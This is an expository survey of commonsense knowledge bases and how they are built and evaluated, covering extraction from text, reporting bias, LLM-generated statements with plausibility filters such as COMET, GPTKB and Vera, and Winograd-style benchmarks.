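| Collection | Source | Statements | Rated typical | Rated salient | Reference sentences found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet | Volunteers and existing resources | 0.5 million | 96% | 79% | 5% |
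| TupleKB | Web pages on school science | 0.3 million | 92% | 36% | 4% |
| Ascent++ | Web crawl | 2.0 million | 88% | 69% | 18% |
| Ascent | Search results | 8.6 million | 79% | 60% | 17% |
| Quasimodo | Questions | 6.3 million | 68% | 39% | 22% |
| TransOMCS | Web text, matched to ConceptNet's relations | 18.5 million | 51% | 40% | 20% |

The salience figures cover only the ten top-ranked statements per subject. The typicality figures are generous because statements rated "sometimes or likely true" counted as typical, so that column is closer to plain precision. Size is a poor guide to coverage, since TransOMCS has nine times as many statements as Ascent++ but covers only about two percentage points more of the reference sentences. Every collection misses most of the reference sentences, although strict matching of wording probably makes the gap look larger than it is.

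### Possible, typical and salient properties

A single score for each statement can't show whether it is true of most members of a class or only of some. "Lions drink milk" is true of cubs, but it would mislead a zookeeper planning meals for adults. In *Joint Reasoning for Multi-Faceted Commonsense Knowledge*, Chalier, Razniewski and Weikum (2020) distinguish four properties. A statement is plausible if it holds for at least some instances in some circumstances, and typical if it holds for most. It is remarkable if it sets the concept apart from its close relatives, as living in prides sets lions apart from other big cats. It is salient if most people would name it spontaneously. For hyenas, eating carcasses is salient, while eating meat is typical but not salient.

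Different applications need different scores. A program that predicts what an animal eats needs typical properties. One that guesses which animal a child is describing needs remarkable properties, and one that checks whether a story is absurd needs only information about what is possible.

Two of Quasimodo's scores are typicality and salience. The typicality of "lions live in prides" is the statement's weight divided by the total weight of all Quasimodo's statements about lions. Its salience is the same weight divided by the total weight of all statements about living in prides, whatever the animal. Eating meat scores low on salience for lions because many other animals do it too.

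Chalier and colleagues instead linked their four scores by rules, such as that whatever is typical is also plausible, and that whatever is typical of big cats in general can't be remarkable in lions. Their program, Dice, looks for the scores that best fit both the evidence and the rules, with exceptions allowed. To test it, they asked people which of two statements about the same subject was more typical. ConceptNet's confidence scores matched people's ordering in only 39% of pairs, and TupleKB's in 37%, while chance would give 50%. Dice's scores matched it in 65% of the ConceptNet pairs and 59% of the TupleKB pairs. The exact figures are uncertain, because the test set had only about 60 pairs for each property and collection, and the raters agreed with each other only moderately. Still, a high confidence score in either collection is not a safe sign that a statement is usually true.

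### Reporting bias

People often leave typical things out of their writing because they aren't worth mentioning. Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), named the mismatch between how often text mentions something and how often it happens "reporting bias". From a large mixture of books, news and blogs, KNEXT extracted about 935,000 instances of the proposition that people may have eyes, but only 1,568 of the proposition that they may have spleens. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" occurred 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Was late" was 15 times as frequent as "was on time".

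Their figures for accidents allow a comparison with real frequencies. The last column below divides their counts of mentions by their counts of crashes.

| | Crashes in the US, 2006 | Miles travelled per crash | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 388,000 | 1,749,000 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 122,000 | 269,000 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 79.7 million | 604,000 | 7,300 |

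By this measure, a plane crash gets about 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash. The ratio is rough because the crash counts cover one country and one year, while the text may describe any accident, including historical and fictional ones. A program that ranked danger by mentions would also place planes above motorcycles, although motorcycles crash about 650 times as often per mile.

Gordon and Van Durme trace the bias to two habits of communication. Speakers leave out what listeners already know or can infer, so they rarely mention "the man with two legs", and they choose topics that interest people. The bias also varies by genre, since a sports page and an encyclopedia overrepresent different things. Hand-built collections can have a similar problem. Cyc once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because the only people from that time in its knowledge base were famous.

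An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that out of a million cartons of milk, 95% are in a fridge and 5% are on a counter. People mention a carton in the fridge once in 10,000 cases, but mention one on the counter once in 100 cases, since it may have gone off. This gives 95 mentions of fridges and 500 of counters:

```
share of mentions = (0.95 × 0.0001) / (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01)
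                  = 95 / 595
                  ≈ 16%
```

Suppose milk is in the fridge 95% of the time, but people are 100 times as likely to mention it when it is somewhere else. Text would then contain 95 mentions of milk in the fridge for every 500 of milk elsewhere, and a program relying on text alone would conclude that milk is in the fridge about 16% of the time. More text doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same. In this example, the typical case becomes the minority in text once people are more than 19 times as likely to mention the exception. If the program knew that the ratio was 100, it could multiply the 95 mentions by 100 and get the correct 95%. But it doesn't know the ratio, which differs from one subject to another. If it assumed a ratio of 20, it would arrive at 79%.

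The number of times a statement is mentioned is therefore a poor measure of its truth, even after a program has removed obvious errors. Gordon and Van Durme report an earlier evaluation of 480 KNEXT propositions in which those found at least twice were better than those found once, but further repetitions made almost no difference. For some purposes, though, the distorted frequencies are more useful than accurate ones. If a program learns that John is a person, it is more useful to infer that he probably has a job than that he has skin cells.

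### Do the remedies work?

Using questions instead of assertions improves coverage. Quasimodo covered more of the reference sentences than any other collection in Nguyen's comparison, with a third as many statements as TransOMCS. Quality suffers, though, as raters accepted only 68% of its statements as typical. Questions are also biased toward what puzzles or amuses people. Nguyen notes that the suggestions for "elephants eat" included "plastic" and "poop". Romero and colleagues added a check against other sources to address this problem, but the classifier they trained for it had a precision of only 61%. Questions are therefore a good source of candidate statements but a poor basis for judging how typical they are.

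Reporting bias, the tendency to leave the obvious unsaid, can itself be evidence of what people take for granted. Gordon and Van Durme list several forms of this inference. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people normally have two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break, and "The tree had no branches" implies that trees usually have them. Gordon and Schubert used simple textual patterns to learn how often people do everyday things. For example, a person's complaint of not having slept in days implies that people normally sleep at least daily.

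In the milk example, this would turn many of the 500 mentions of counters into evidence for the fridge. "Somebody left the milk out" only makes sense as a complaint if milk belongs somewhere else. But the method shows the direction of a rule better than its strength, since people would make the same complaint if 80% of cartons were in fridges. It also fails when a sentence doesn't indicate the normal case. For example, "Molly handed me a blue pencil" suggests that pencils aren't always blue, but not what colour they usually are. And the method can't find facts if nobody ever reports an exception to them. Gordon and Van Durme discuss these remedies but don't measure how much each one helps.

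Combining sources works when they have different gaps. Quasimodo checked its candidates against Wikipedia, Google Books, image captions and photo tags. Books and encyclopedias omit many of the same obvious facts, so agreement between them adds little. A photograph, however, can show a pencil's colour even if its owner would never mention it. Rules can also correct counts. A later version of KNEXT used the rule that if some members of a class have a body part, nearly all do, so it could infer that nearly everyone has a spleen, however rarely people write about spleens.

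Dice measures the effect of such a combination most clearly. With ConceptNet as the starting point, statistical evidence alone matched people's preferences in 58% of pairs, averaged over the four properties, while rules alone matched them in 51% and the two together in 66%. Gordon and Van Durme also suggest asking people to rate extracted statements. This still takes labour, but less than writing the statements, because a rater can recognise that most people have a spleen far more easily than she would think of entering it.

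### What is still in use

By the time Nguyen defended his dissertation in April 2025, he expected language models to replace extraction from text as the main way of building such collections. The set of culture-specific statements he generated with GPT-3.5 was larger and better than the set he had extracted from the web, and took less manual work.

Developers in 2025 and 2026 still filter web pages and remove near-duplicates, now mostly to prepare training text for language models. Projects that generate statements instead of extracting them also have to merge rewordings and score the output. The distinction between what is typical and what is salient remains useful whatever the source, and researchers now ask whether language models themselves show reporting bias.

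The finished collections are mainly useful for retrieval, in which a program looks up relevant statements and adds them to a model's input. The benefit depends on the model. When Nguyen gave statements from Ascent++ to RoBERTa, a model from 2019, the share of missing words it guessed correctly on the first try rose from 8.1% to 13.3%. But when GPT-3 answered 100 everyday questions, raters scored its answers 2.47 out of 3 for correctness without added statements and 2.32 with those from Ascent++, and every other collection he tried did worse. Current models have far more knowledge than GPT-3, so adding general statements like these probably helps them even less.

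Retrieval is more promising for exceptions and little-known cases. In May 2024, a user told GPT-3.5 that they had seen an elephant drink milk, and the model replied that this was highly unlikely. After Nguyen added the statement "Baby elephants drink milk", the model distinguished calves from adults. This is one hand-picked exchange with an old model, but it shows how one correct statement about a subgroup can prevent an error.

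Extraction also lets an engineer trace a false statement back to its source sentences and see whether the page was wrong, the parser misread it, or the program merged two different claims. For example, KNEXT learned that "Lies may be true" from repeated mentions of the film *True Lies*, a mistake that is obvious from the source sentences.

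## Generating statements with a language model and filtering them

Language models are pretrained on the kind of web text that extraction programs parse, so a builder can get statements from a language model instead of from the pages. The builder first gets the model to produce statements in a fixed form, either by fine-tuning it (continuing its training on existing statements) or by prompting it with a task description and a few examples. The model then generates statements in bulk, with some randomness so that repeated requests give different answers. Software merges duplicates, a scoring model rates the remaining statements, and the builder drops those below a chosen score. Finally, people judge a random sample to estimate the collection's precision.

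In Maria's case, a prompt might list ten everyday events, each with a human-written consequence, and end with "X leaves the milk out all weekend. As a result, X". The model might continue with "has to pour it away", and a second request might give "buys more milk", without anyone having to find a web page that mentions either consequence.

### COMET: completing triples that people began

Fine-tuning came first. Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *COMET*, took GPT, an early language model from OpenAI, and trained it further on 710,000 triples from ATOMIC, the crowd-written collection of if-then statements. The model received a subject and a relation, such as "X goes to the mall" and X's intention, and had to produce the object, "to buy clothes". Training minimised the quantity

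```
L = − Σ log P(word | all earlier words)
```

summed over the words of the object only, which makes the recorded ending more probable after that beginning.

Crowd workers then judged the model's endings for 100 events that were not in its training data. When the model chose the most probable word at each step, they accepted 77.5% of its endings, compared with 86% of endings written by people. When it generated ten endings for each event and relation, they accepted 56%. That is still five or six acceptable endings out of ten, so the longer list is better for a builder who has a good filter.

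Pretraining helped less than one might expect, since the same network trained on ATOMIC from random weights scored 49.5% on the ten-ending test. But pretraining did save labour, because with only a tenth of the triples, the pretrained model produced endings that overlapped with the human ones almost as much as those of the network trained from random weights on all the triples. People still had to write a large collection before COMET could be trained, and in this test they also supplied the events.

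### A large model writes and a small one rejects

West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, removed most of that dependence by prompting GPT-3, a much larger model. Distillation means training a small model on a large one's output, and "symbolic" means that the output is readable text. They chose 100 well-formed events from the 2020 version of ATOMIC, listed ten randomly selected ones in each prompt as numbered items, and had GPT-3 write the next item. This produced 165,000 distinct events, compared with 6,200 in the human-written collection.

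For each event, a smaller version of GPT-3 then wrote ten endings for each of seven relations. The prompt expressed each relation in words, so entries for preconditions continued with "For this to happen, X needed to". Removing duplicates and fragments reduced about 11.6 million endings to 6.46 million triples. West and colleagues estimate that this cost $6,000, or a tenth of a cent per triple, compared with six cents for a human-written triple.

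Raters accepted 78.5% of these triples, compared with 86.8% of those in the human collection. To close the gap, West and colleagues had people judge 10,000 of the generated triples and used 8,000 of those judgements to train a critic, a model that predicts whether a person would accept a triple. The critic is about 500 times smaller than the largest GPT-3. The cutoff applied to its scores determines how many triples are removed. The last column below shows the size of each collection multiplied by its acceptance rate.

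| Collection | Triples | Accepted by raters | Acceptable triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, same relations | 0.6 million | 86.8% | 0.5 million |
| GPT-3, no filter | 6.5 million | 78.5% | 5.1 million |
| Lightest filter | 5.1 million | 88.4% | 4.5 million |
| Middle filter | 4.4 million | 91.5% | 4.0 million |
| Strict filter | 3.0 million | 95.3% | 2.9 million |
| Strictest filter | 2.5 million | 96.4% | 2.4 million |

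With the lightest filter, the generated collection was more precise than the human collection and had nearly nine times as many acceptable triples. Stricter filters discard more acceptable triples than the acceptance rates suggest. The strictest one removed 4 million triples, of which raters would have accepted about 2.7 million.

The critic caught events or endings that were nonsense on their own, such as "PersonX has a fire in the bath", and pairs that made sense separately but clashed, as when X can't find his shirt and as a result is wearing a shirt. To test whether the critic compared the two halves, West and colleagues built a version that could judge each half but not their combination. On a measure of how well a model ranks good triples above bad ones, random guessing scored 79, this version 87 and the full critic 94. About half of the critic's advantage over chance therefore came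 from spotting clumsy phrases, which is easier than checking common sense. The experiment covered only causes and effects of people's actions, so it doesn't show that the method works for physical or temporal knowledge.

### GPTKB: a knowledge base from one model

Later projects generated statements without starting from an existing collection. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe one of these, GPTKB, in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*. They began with one subject, the engineer Vannevar Bush, and asked GPT-4o-mini for triples about him. The model then picked out the named entities among the objects of these triples, such as MIT, and each became the subject of a new request. This produced 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities in 27 hours and cost $3,500.

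Quality fell as the procedure moved away from its starting point, much as errors had spread in NELL. Web searches confirmed fewer of the subjects at each step, and the model extended series of fictional characters with made-up ones such as "Officer K.I.T.T. XVI". Another language model compared a sample of triples with search results and rated 31% true, 61% plausible, 1% implausible and 7% false.

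The second version, *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), used the stronger GPT-4.1 to generate about 100 million triples for $14,000. It still identified entities by name, which merges the city of Munich with the film *Munich* and treats "Île-de-France" and "Île-de-France region" as different entities. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes GPTKB 2.0, which gives every entity a number and a one-line description. Before adding a new name, the program retrieves the five most similar entries and asks a model whether one of them is the same thing.

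Duplicates do less damage in GPTKB 2.0. It lists 30 members of the eurozone, while a version that relied on names listed 365. The real number was 21. The comparisons have to happen partly in sequence, so the run took 70 days. It cost $6,992 and produced 38.4 million triples, or about 5,500 per dollar. People checked 200 of them and found 94.5% true and 2% false. This is a large improvement on the first version, although the two checks aren't strictly comparable because the first often found no evidence either way in the five search results it used.

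GPTKB contains little common sense because only named entities become new subjects. Hu and colleagues imposed this rule after early runs drifted into translations and facts about words. The rule limits the search, but under it the model would never be asked for facts about "milk".

Repeating the procedure doesn't produce the same collection. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, ran it ten times on each of three narrow topics. The runs were similar in size, but on ancient Babylon only about a third of the entity names in two runs matched exactly, and just over half had a close match in meaning. Overlap was lowest for entities too obscure to appear in Wikidata, a large public knowledge base. Some models never finished. After four days, Llama 4 Scout had written 2.5 million triples about Babylon, mostly invented, while GPT-4.1-mini stopped on its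 own at about 12,000. A builder should therefore try a small topic first and merge several runs.

### Collections of cultural knowledge

Common sense that holds in one country may not hold in another. *Cultural Commonsense Knowledge for Intercultural Dialogues* (Nguyen, Razniewski and Weikum, 2024) describes Mango, a system that uses GPT-3.5 to generate culture-specific statements. Each statement links a concept, a cultural group and a sentence, as in (tipping, Japan, not a common practice).

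Mango started with about 20,000 concepts, mostly from ConceptNet, and 286 places and religions. It prompted the model about each concept and each culture separately, about 42,000 subjects in all, and the model supplied the matching culture or concept. Pairing every concept that eventually appeared with every group would have produced some 460 million combinations, many of them senseless. Each prompt included five examples of contrasts between cultures and was run five times.

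This gave 581,563 distinct statements. Simple rules removed those that were too long, too short or about vague groups such as "other cultures", which left 507,780. The program grouped similar concepts, then similar cultures, then similar statements. For example, it grouped "leaving tip" in "Japanese culture" with "tipping" in "Japan", and GPT-3.5 summarised the group in one sentence as tipping being uncommon in Japan and potentially rude. The final collection has 167,396 groups, each with a count of how often its members appeared.

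The counts help rank statements about one culture, but coverage is uneven across cultures. Mango has 9,097 statements about the United States and 73 about Maori culture. It also has 5,788 about "Western countries", a group so broad that many of those statements must have large exceptions.

Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, asked GPT-4o for chains of steps instead of single facts, because something like a wedding is a sequence of actions. They did this in English and in the local language for five countries, and had two native speakers per country judge the results. Contrary to their expectation that the local language would work best, judges accepted 81% to 89% of the English statements for China, Egypt, Japan and Indonesia as correct, compared with 71% to 85% of the local-language ones. The judges considered 57% of the English statements for Egypt specific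 to the country, but only 13% of the Arabic ones.

Giving smaller models the most relevant statements had mixed effects. Across a dozen models, average accuracy on questions about Indonesian culture rose by about one percentage point. On questions about Arab culture, the change ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 0.4, depending on the kind of statement. Some individual models changed much more. The same Arabic statements raised one model's accuracy from 49% to 60% and lowered another's from 57% to 43%. Cultural statements also risk stereotyping. Tonga and colleagues did not test for this systematically, and they advise against using the collection in products without further care.

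### Plausibility models

West and colleagues' critic scores only if-then triples like those it was trained on, whereas a plausibility model scores many kinds of statements. The best-known plausibility model is Vera, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *VERA* and trained on about 7 million true and false statements from 19 question-answering datasets and two knowledge bases. On the benchmarks used in its training, Vera averaged 86% accuracy, compared with 37% for West and colleagues' critic.

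True statements are easy to get from such sources, but false ones need some ingenuity. Vera's developers made them in several ways:

- They combined a question with each of its wrong answers.
- They had a small language model propose 50 answers and added the three least probable, provided that each had a probability below 0.15.
- They replaced the subject of a knowledge-base entry with random subjects from the same collection, which turns "bicycles have wheels" into, say, "rivers have wheels".

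The network converts a statement *x* into a list of numbers *h(x)*, then into a single number *z*, and finally into a score between 0 and 1:

```
z = w · h(x) + b
score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))
```

Training adjusts the network and the weights *w* and *b* towards three goals. Scores should approach 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones. The true statement should outscore the false ones made from the same question. Statements with the same label should have similar lists of numbers, while those with opposite labels should have different ones. The developers set *T* only after training, on separate data, because the raw scores were overconfident. With *z* = 2, for example, the score is 0.88 without *T* and 0.73 with *T* = 2. Ideally, 73% of the statements that score 0.73 are true. Vera's average deviation from this ideal was at most 3 percentage points on benchmarks and 8 on statements from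 other language models.

*Counterfactual Samples Constructing and Training for Commonsense Statements Estimation* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) presents CCSG, a training method that creates false examples that are closer to the true ones. It calculates how strongly each word affects the score, then swaps the most influential words for similar ones. For example, replacing "swim" with "run" in "ducks swim on the pond" makes the sentence false by changing one word. To create a matching true example, CCSG keeps the sentence unchanged and randomly switches off a few of the network's internal values. It then trains the model to give both true versions similar representations and the altered sentence a different one, so that the model can't rely on superficial patterns in the wording.

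CCSG averaged 87.5% on nine datasets, compared with Vera's 84.4%, but did worse on two of them. Its developers suspect that the generated falsehoods add noise when a dataset is small or specialised. The swaps may also cause errors directly, since replacing "milk" with "cream" in "milk sours in the heat" produces another true statement.

Both groups tested whether filtering statements helps a model answer questions. GPT-3 wrote a few statements for each question as it came up, and a smaller model answered with these statements as input. In Vera's test, accuracy was 60.5% without statements, 67.4% with all of GPT-3's statements, and 70.7% with only those that scored above 0.5. Filtering raised the benefit of the statements from 7 points to 10. In the CCSG test, on a slightly different set of questions, accuracy was 58.4% without statements, 66.6% with all of them, 68.7% with Vera's filter,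 and 70.6% with CCSG's. The answering model was small and is now old. A stronger one would probably be better at ignoring false statements, so it should gain less from filtering.

Builders can also prompt a general language model to score the statements. *Less is More* (2025) gives such a prompt, with a scale from 0 to 1 and criteria that include accuracy, specificity and relevance. The relevance criterion is a poor choice for common sense because it requires connections to be "not trivial", and a common-sense collection needs trivial statements such as "Milk is a liquid".

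### What a filter discards

In a hypothetical example, a model writes 1,000 statements, of which 700 are true. A filter keeps 90% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones.

| | True | False | Total | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 70% |
| Kept | 630 | 60 | 690 | 91% |
| Discarded | 70 | 240 | 310 | 23% |

The filter improves precision from 70% to 91% but discards 70 true statements. If only 400 of the 1,000 statements had been true, the same filter would have kept 360 true and 120 false ones, a precision of 75%. A better generator therefore improves the final collection even if the filter stays the same.

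The 70 lost statements are unlikely to be a random sample. Suppose 600 of the true statements are ordinary, such as "milk goes in the fridge", and 100 are unusual, such as "unopened long-life milk can stay in the cupboard". If the filter keeps 95% of the ordinary statements and 60% of the unusual ones, it still keeps 630 in total. But 40 of the 70 lost statements are unusual, although only a seventh of the true statements were.

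The way plausibility models are trained makes this pattern likely. Vera's false examples include answers that a small language model found improbable and entries with random subjects, so the model learns to associate unusual statements with falsehood. Its developers acknowledge that some of the altered entries may be true. Human raters can have the same bias if they reject a true statement because they have never encountered the exception it describes. Merging runs by frequency adds to the problem, since Giordano and Razniewski found that the least-known items recur least often.

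West and colleagues checked whether their filter hurt diversity. The share of triples whose wording differed clearly from others about the same event and relation rose from 68% to 80% under the strictest filter, perhaps because GPT-3's errors tended to have similar phrasing. The filter therefore did not leave only repetitive triples. But the measure compares wording, not how common the facts are, so it doesn't show whether rare truths survived.

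A builder can estimate how many true statements the filter discards by checking a sample of the discarded statements as well as the kept ones. In the invented example, 100 discarded statements would contain about 23 true ones, and a person reading them could see whether the true ones are mostly exceptions. If so, the builder can lower the cutoff for statements that name a condition or a narrower subject. More false statements would get through, but it is easier to find and delete a false claim about long-life milk than to notice that a true one is missing.

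### Can a model write down more than it holds?

The central objection to this method, that the collection adds nothing the model hasn't already learned, is largely correct about new facts. GPTKB 2.0 reflects its source model's knowledge at the time of training, including outdated beliefs, and using the same model as a filter would tend to let the same mistakes through. Gaps appear first in rare knowledge. *REAP* (Bui, Do and Nguyen, 2026) describes a system entered in a competition to list facts from a model's memory, without looking anything up. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and coverage, the system scored 0.95 on countries' land borders but 0.23 on the capacity of stadiums and other venues.

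But a model holds more knowledge than it produces in response to a simple request. When Bui and colleagues prompted the model in steps suited to each type of fact, its overall score on the validation questions rose from 0.43 to 0.65 with the same weights. One step asked whether an answer existed, so that the model could leave the place of death blank for a living person. Without that step, the score was 0.57. Someone building a collection of statements can do this prompting once and store the results, whereas a user who asks the model a casual question may get a worse answer.

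A written collection is also easier to inspect. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) presents a website where anyone can browse the triples and see why the program merged two names. Queries over the whole collection reveal patterns that single questions would miss. Hu and colleagues found about 70,000 men and 34,000 women in the collection, and 86,000 entries for the United States against 1,000 for China. These counts describe the model's output under one procedure, so they only approximate what its weights contain.

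Being able to correct the collection is a weaker advantage, because deleting a false triple from it doesn't change the model. Generated triples also lack the source sentences that let an engineer trace an error in a collection extracted from text. GPTKB 2.0 attaches no references, so anyone who doubts a triple has to look for evidence elsewhere.

The best evidence against the objection comes from training smaller models. West and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model, on triples generated by GPT-3 and had people judge its endings for new events. Raters accepted 73% of GPT-3's own endings, 78% of the small model's after training on the unfiltered triples, and 87.5% after training on the strictest selection. Training the small model on human-written triples gave 81.5%. Part of the improvement came from outside GPT-3, because the critic that selected the triples had learned from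 8,000 human judgements about which statements are acceptable. Those judgements improved a collection of millions of triples and took far less effort than writing the triples by hand would have.

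## Learning without written statements: pretraining on text, images and video

A language model can write out millions of everyday statements only because pretraining has already put something equivalent into its weights. The network is trained to predict the next word of a text or, in other systems, the hidden part of a video, and any common sense it acquires is a by-product.

### What predicting the next word requires

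Here are two sentences that break off at the same point:

*The milk had stood on the counter all weekend, so Maria poured it into the …*

*The milk had been in the fridge overnight, so Maria poured it into the …*

Both "sink" and "coffee" are grammatical in either sentence. Suppose that in real text the first continues with "sink" nine times out of ten and with "coffee" once, while for the second it is the other way round. At each word, the training procedure calculates a loss of −ln P, where P is the probability that the network gave to the word that actually came next. If both sentences are equally common, a network that ignores where the milk stood can do no better than to give each word 50%. One that takes the place into account can do better:

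```
ignoring the place:   −ln 0.5                          = 0.69
using the place:      −(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1)   = 0.33
```

Training favours weights that distinguish food left on the counter for a weekend from food kept in the fridge overnight. Sentences about yoghurt, picnics, smells and upset stomachs favour the same distinction. A network with limited capacity does better by learning one regularity that covers all these cases than by learning a separate rule for each.

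But the loss rewards good predictions however the network arrives at them. A network could also learn that "counter" and "weekend" tend to appear with "sink", without gaining any real knowledge about milk. Researchers needed a test that a network couldn't pass with such word associations alone.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed such a test in 2010. He started from a pair of sentences in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis, in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" either feared or advocated violence. Lenat had used nearly the same pair to argue that a program needs common sense before it can read. The best-known of Levesque's own pairs is this one:

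*The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.*

*The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.*

In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," "it" means the trophy. If "small" replaces "big," "it" means the suitcase. Since only one word differs, the reader must know something about how objects fit into containers. A pair of sentences like this is called a Winograd schema. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) proposed a collection of them as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation.

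The program receives one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, and has to pick the right noun. Guessing scores 50% on average, and so does any strategy that ignores the changed word, such as always picking the nearer noun, because it is right for exactly one sentence in each pair. The rules also exclude pairs that a program could solve from how often words appear together. For example, they exclude "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

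Ernest Davis wrote most of the schemas, at about three an hour, and the standard collection has 273 sentences. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that the only formal contest, held in 2016, used 60 similar pronoun problems. The best of the six entries scored 58%. Nobody won a prize, according to NYU's official web page, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. Most contestants had given their programs only the knowledge needed for the published examples, which did not help with new ones.

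Explicit knowledge could work in principle. One logic program solved 84% of the schemas when people analysed the sentences and entered the background knowledge by hand, but fewer than half when software did the analysis.

Language models made both steps unnecessary. Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, replaced the pronoun with each noun in turn and compared the probabilities that a model gave to the results. They did this in two ways:

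```
full score    = P(The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy is too big)
partial score = P(is too big | The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy)
```

They calculated the same scores with "the suitcase" in place of the second "the trophy" and chose the noun with the higher score. The partial score usually worked better. The full score includes the probability of the noun itself, which the model has to assign before it reaches the words "too big". In a typical mistake, the model simply gave one of the two nouns a higher probability at that point.

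Combining 14 models gave 63.7%, compared with 52.8% for the best earlier system, which used knowledge bases. Trinh and Le also checked which words contributed most to each choice. In 97 of 133 cases, the word that distinguishes the schema's two sentences was among the top two, so the models were often responding to the right part of the sentence.

Accuracy then rose quickly, as the results that Kocijan and colleagues collected show.

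| Year | System | Accuracy on the 273 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Neural network with knowledge bases | 52.8% |
| 2018 | 14 language models combined | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 70.7% |
| 2019 | BERT, trained further on pronoun problems | 72.5% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa, trained further on WinoGrande | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, with no further training | 88.3% |
| | People, on 143 of the schemas | 92.1% |

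### Why WinoGrande followed, and what the designers concluded

The scores near 90% made researchers suspicious, because few believed these models had human-like common sense. Earlier work had found that about 13.5% of the questions could be answered from word associations. In one, a tree has crashed through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. Repairs are mentioned with roofs much more often than with trees.

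Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) therefore built a much larger test, *WinoGrande*, and tried to remove such clues automatically. Crowd workers wrote pairs of sentences, each pair built around a word from a randomly assigned how-to article to keep the subjects varied. Other workers checked the 77,000 resulting questions and accepted 53,000.

The filter turned each question into an embedding, using a version of RoBERTa trained on 6,000 of the questions. It then trained 64 very simple classifiers, each on 10,000 random questions, to predict the answers to the rest. If at least 75% of the predictions for a question were right, the question was probably too easy. The program removed up to 500 of the easiest questions, then repeated the procedure. One removed question asked who "he" was in a sentence saying that William could only climb beginner walls while Jason climbed advanced ones because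 he was very weak. A model can answer this by matching the unflattering word "weak" to the unflattering description of William.

The remaining 12,282 questions were harder. The best model scored 79.1%, while people scored 94%. Within about two years, a model trained on several common-sense datasets reached 91%. More general models have also done well with less training of this kind. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists 87.5% for GPT-4, which was given only a few examples.

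The filter also damaged the original paired design, often removing one sentence of a pair and keeping the other. Kocijan and colleagues found that 56% of the remaining questions had no partner. Without complete pairs, a habit such as picking the nearer noun is no longer guaranteed to score 50%. Kocijan and colleagues also found questions that were badly written or solvable by association, for example one linking anxiety to "terrible nerves".

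Two of the retrospective's five authors, Davis and Morgenstern, had helped to design the challenge. It was meant to be easy for people, simple to score, and a measure of common-sense reasoning, and all five conclude that it met only the first two aims. They think the central mistake was to assume that machines must use common sense to resolve pronouns because people do. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis of this in a 2011 email and predicted that the challenge would lead to clever techniques for one narrow kind of sentence. Models that chose the right noun often couldn't pick the correct explanation for their choice.

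This conclusion is convincing about the test but less so about the models. A model trained on thousands of similar questions may well have learned tricks specific to pronouns, but GPT-3 had no such training and still scored 88.3%. However, the schemas had been on the web for years, so GPT-3 may have seen some of them in pretraining. A high score could therefore come from real knowledge of trophies and suitcases, memory of the question, or both. Kocijan and colleagues point out that the knowledge behind the trophy sentence should also help a robot pack a container or a program follow a film of somebody packing, and a pronoun test can't show whether it does.

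### Reporting bias inside trained models

Language models learn from the same text that led the extraction programs to errors, so they may inherit its reporting bias, the tendency of writers to mention the unusual more often than the usual. If texts mention milk on the counter more often than milk in the fridge, a model that predicts the text perfectly will expect the counter, even though milk is usually in the fridge.

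The same model can still know where milk belongs, because it has also learned from complaints about milk left out and from answers to questions about storing food. Its story completions and its answers about where people keep milk may therefore give different impressions of what it knows. Some writers also state outright that flying is safer than driving, which a program that only counts mentions of crashes would miss. People rarely write about sizes, but sentences about packing imply that suitcases are larger than socks.

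Colour errors give direct evidence that uneven text affects a model. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) examined them in four open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with up to eight billion parameters. The larger the gap between how often the colours in question appeared in the training data, the more likely a biased answer was. An increase of one standard deviation in this gap multiplied the odds of a biased answer by between 5.7 and 9.3, depending on the model. But the gap was a weak guide to individual cases. In a pair of one biased and one unbiased answer, the biased one would have the larger gap only 58% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Factors other than frequency must explain many of the errors.

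Images help models learn about colour. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) report in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that models trained on captioned images handle colour well, even though "green banana" is a more common phrase than "yellow banana". One reason they give is that a colour looks much the same on different objects, such as black shoes and a black horse, so what a model learns from one object carries over to others. This is harder with "before", because "before a game" and "before an exam" have almost nothing visible in common.

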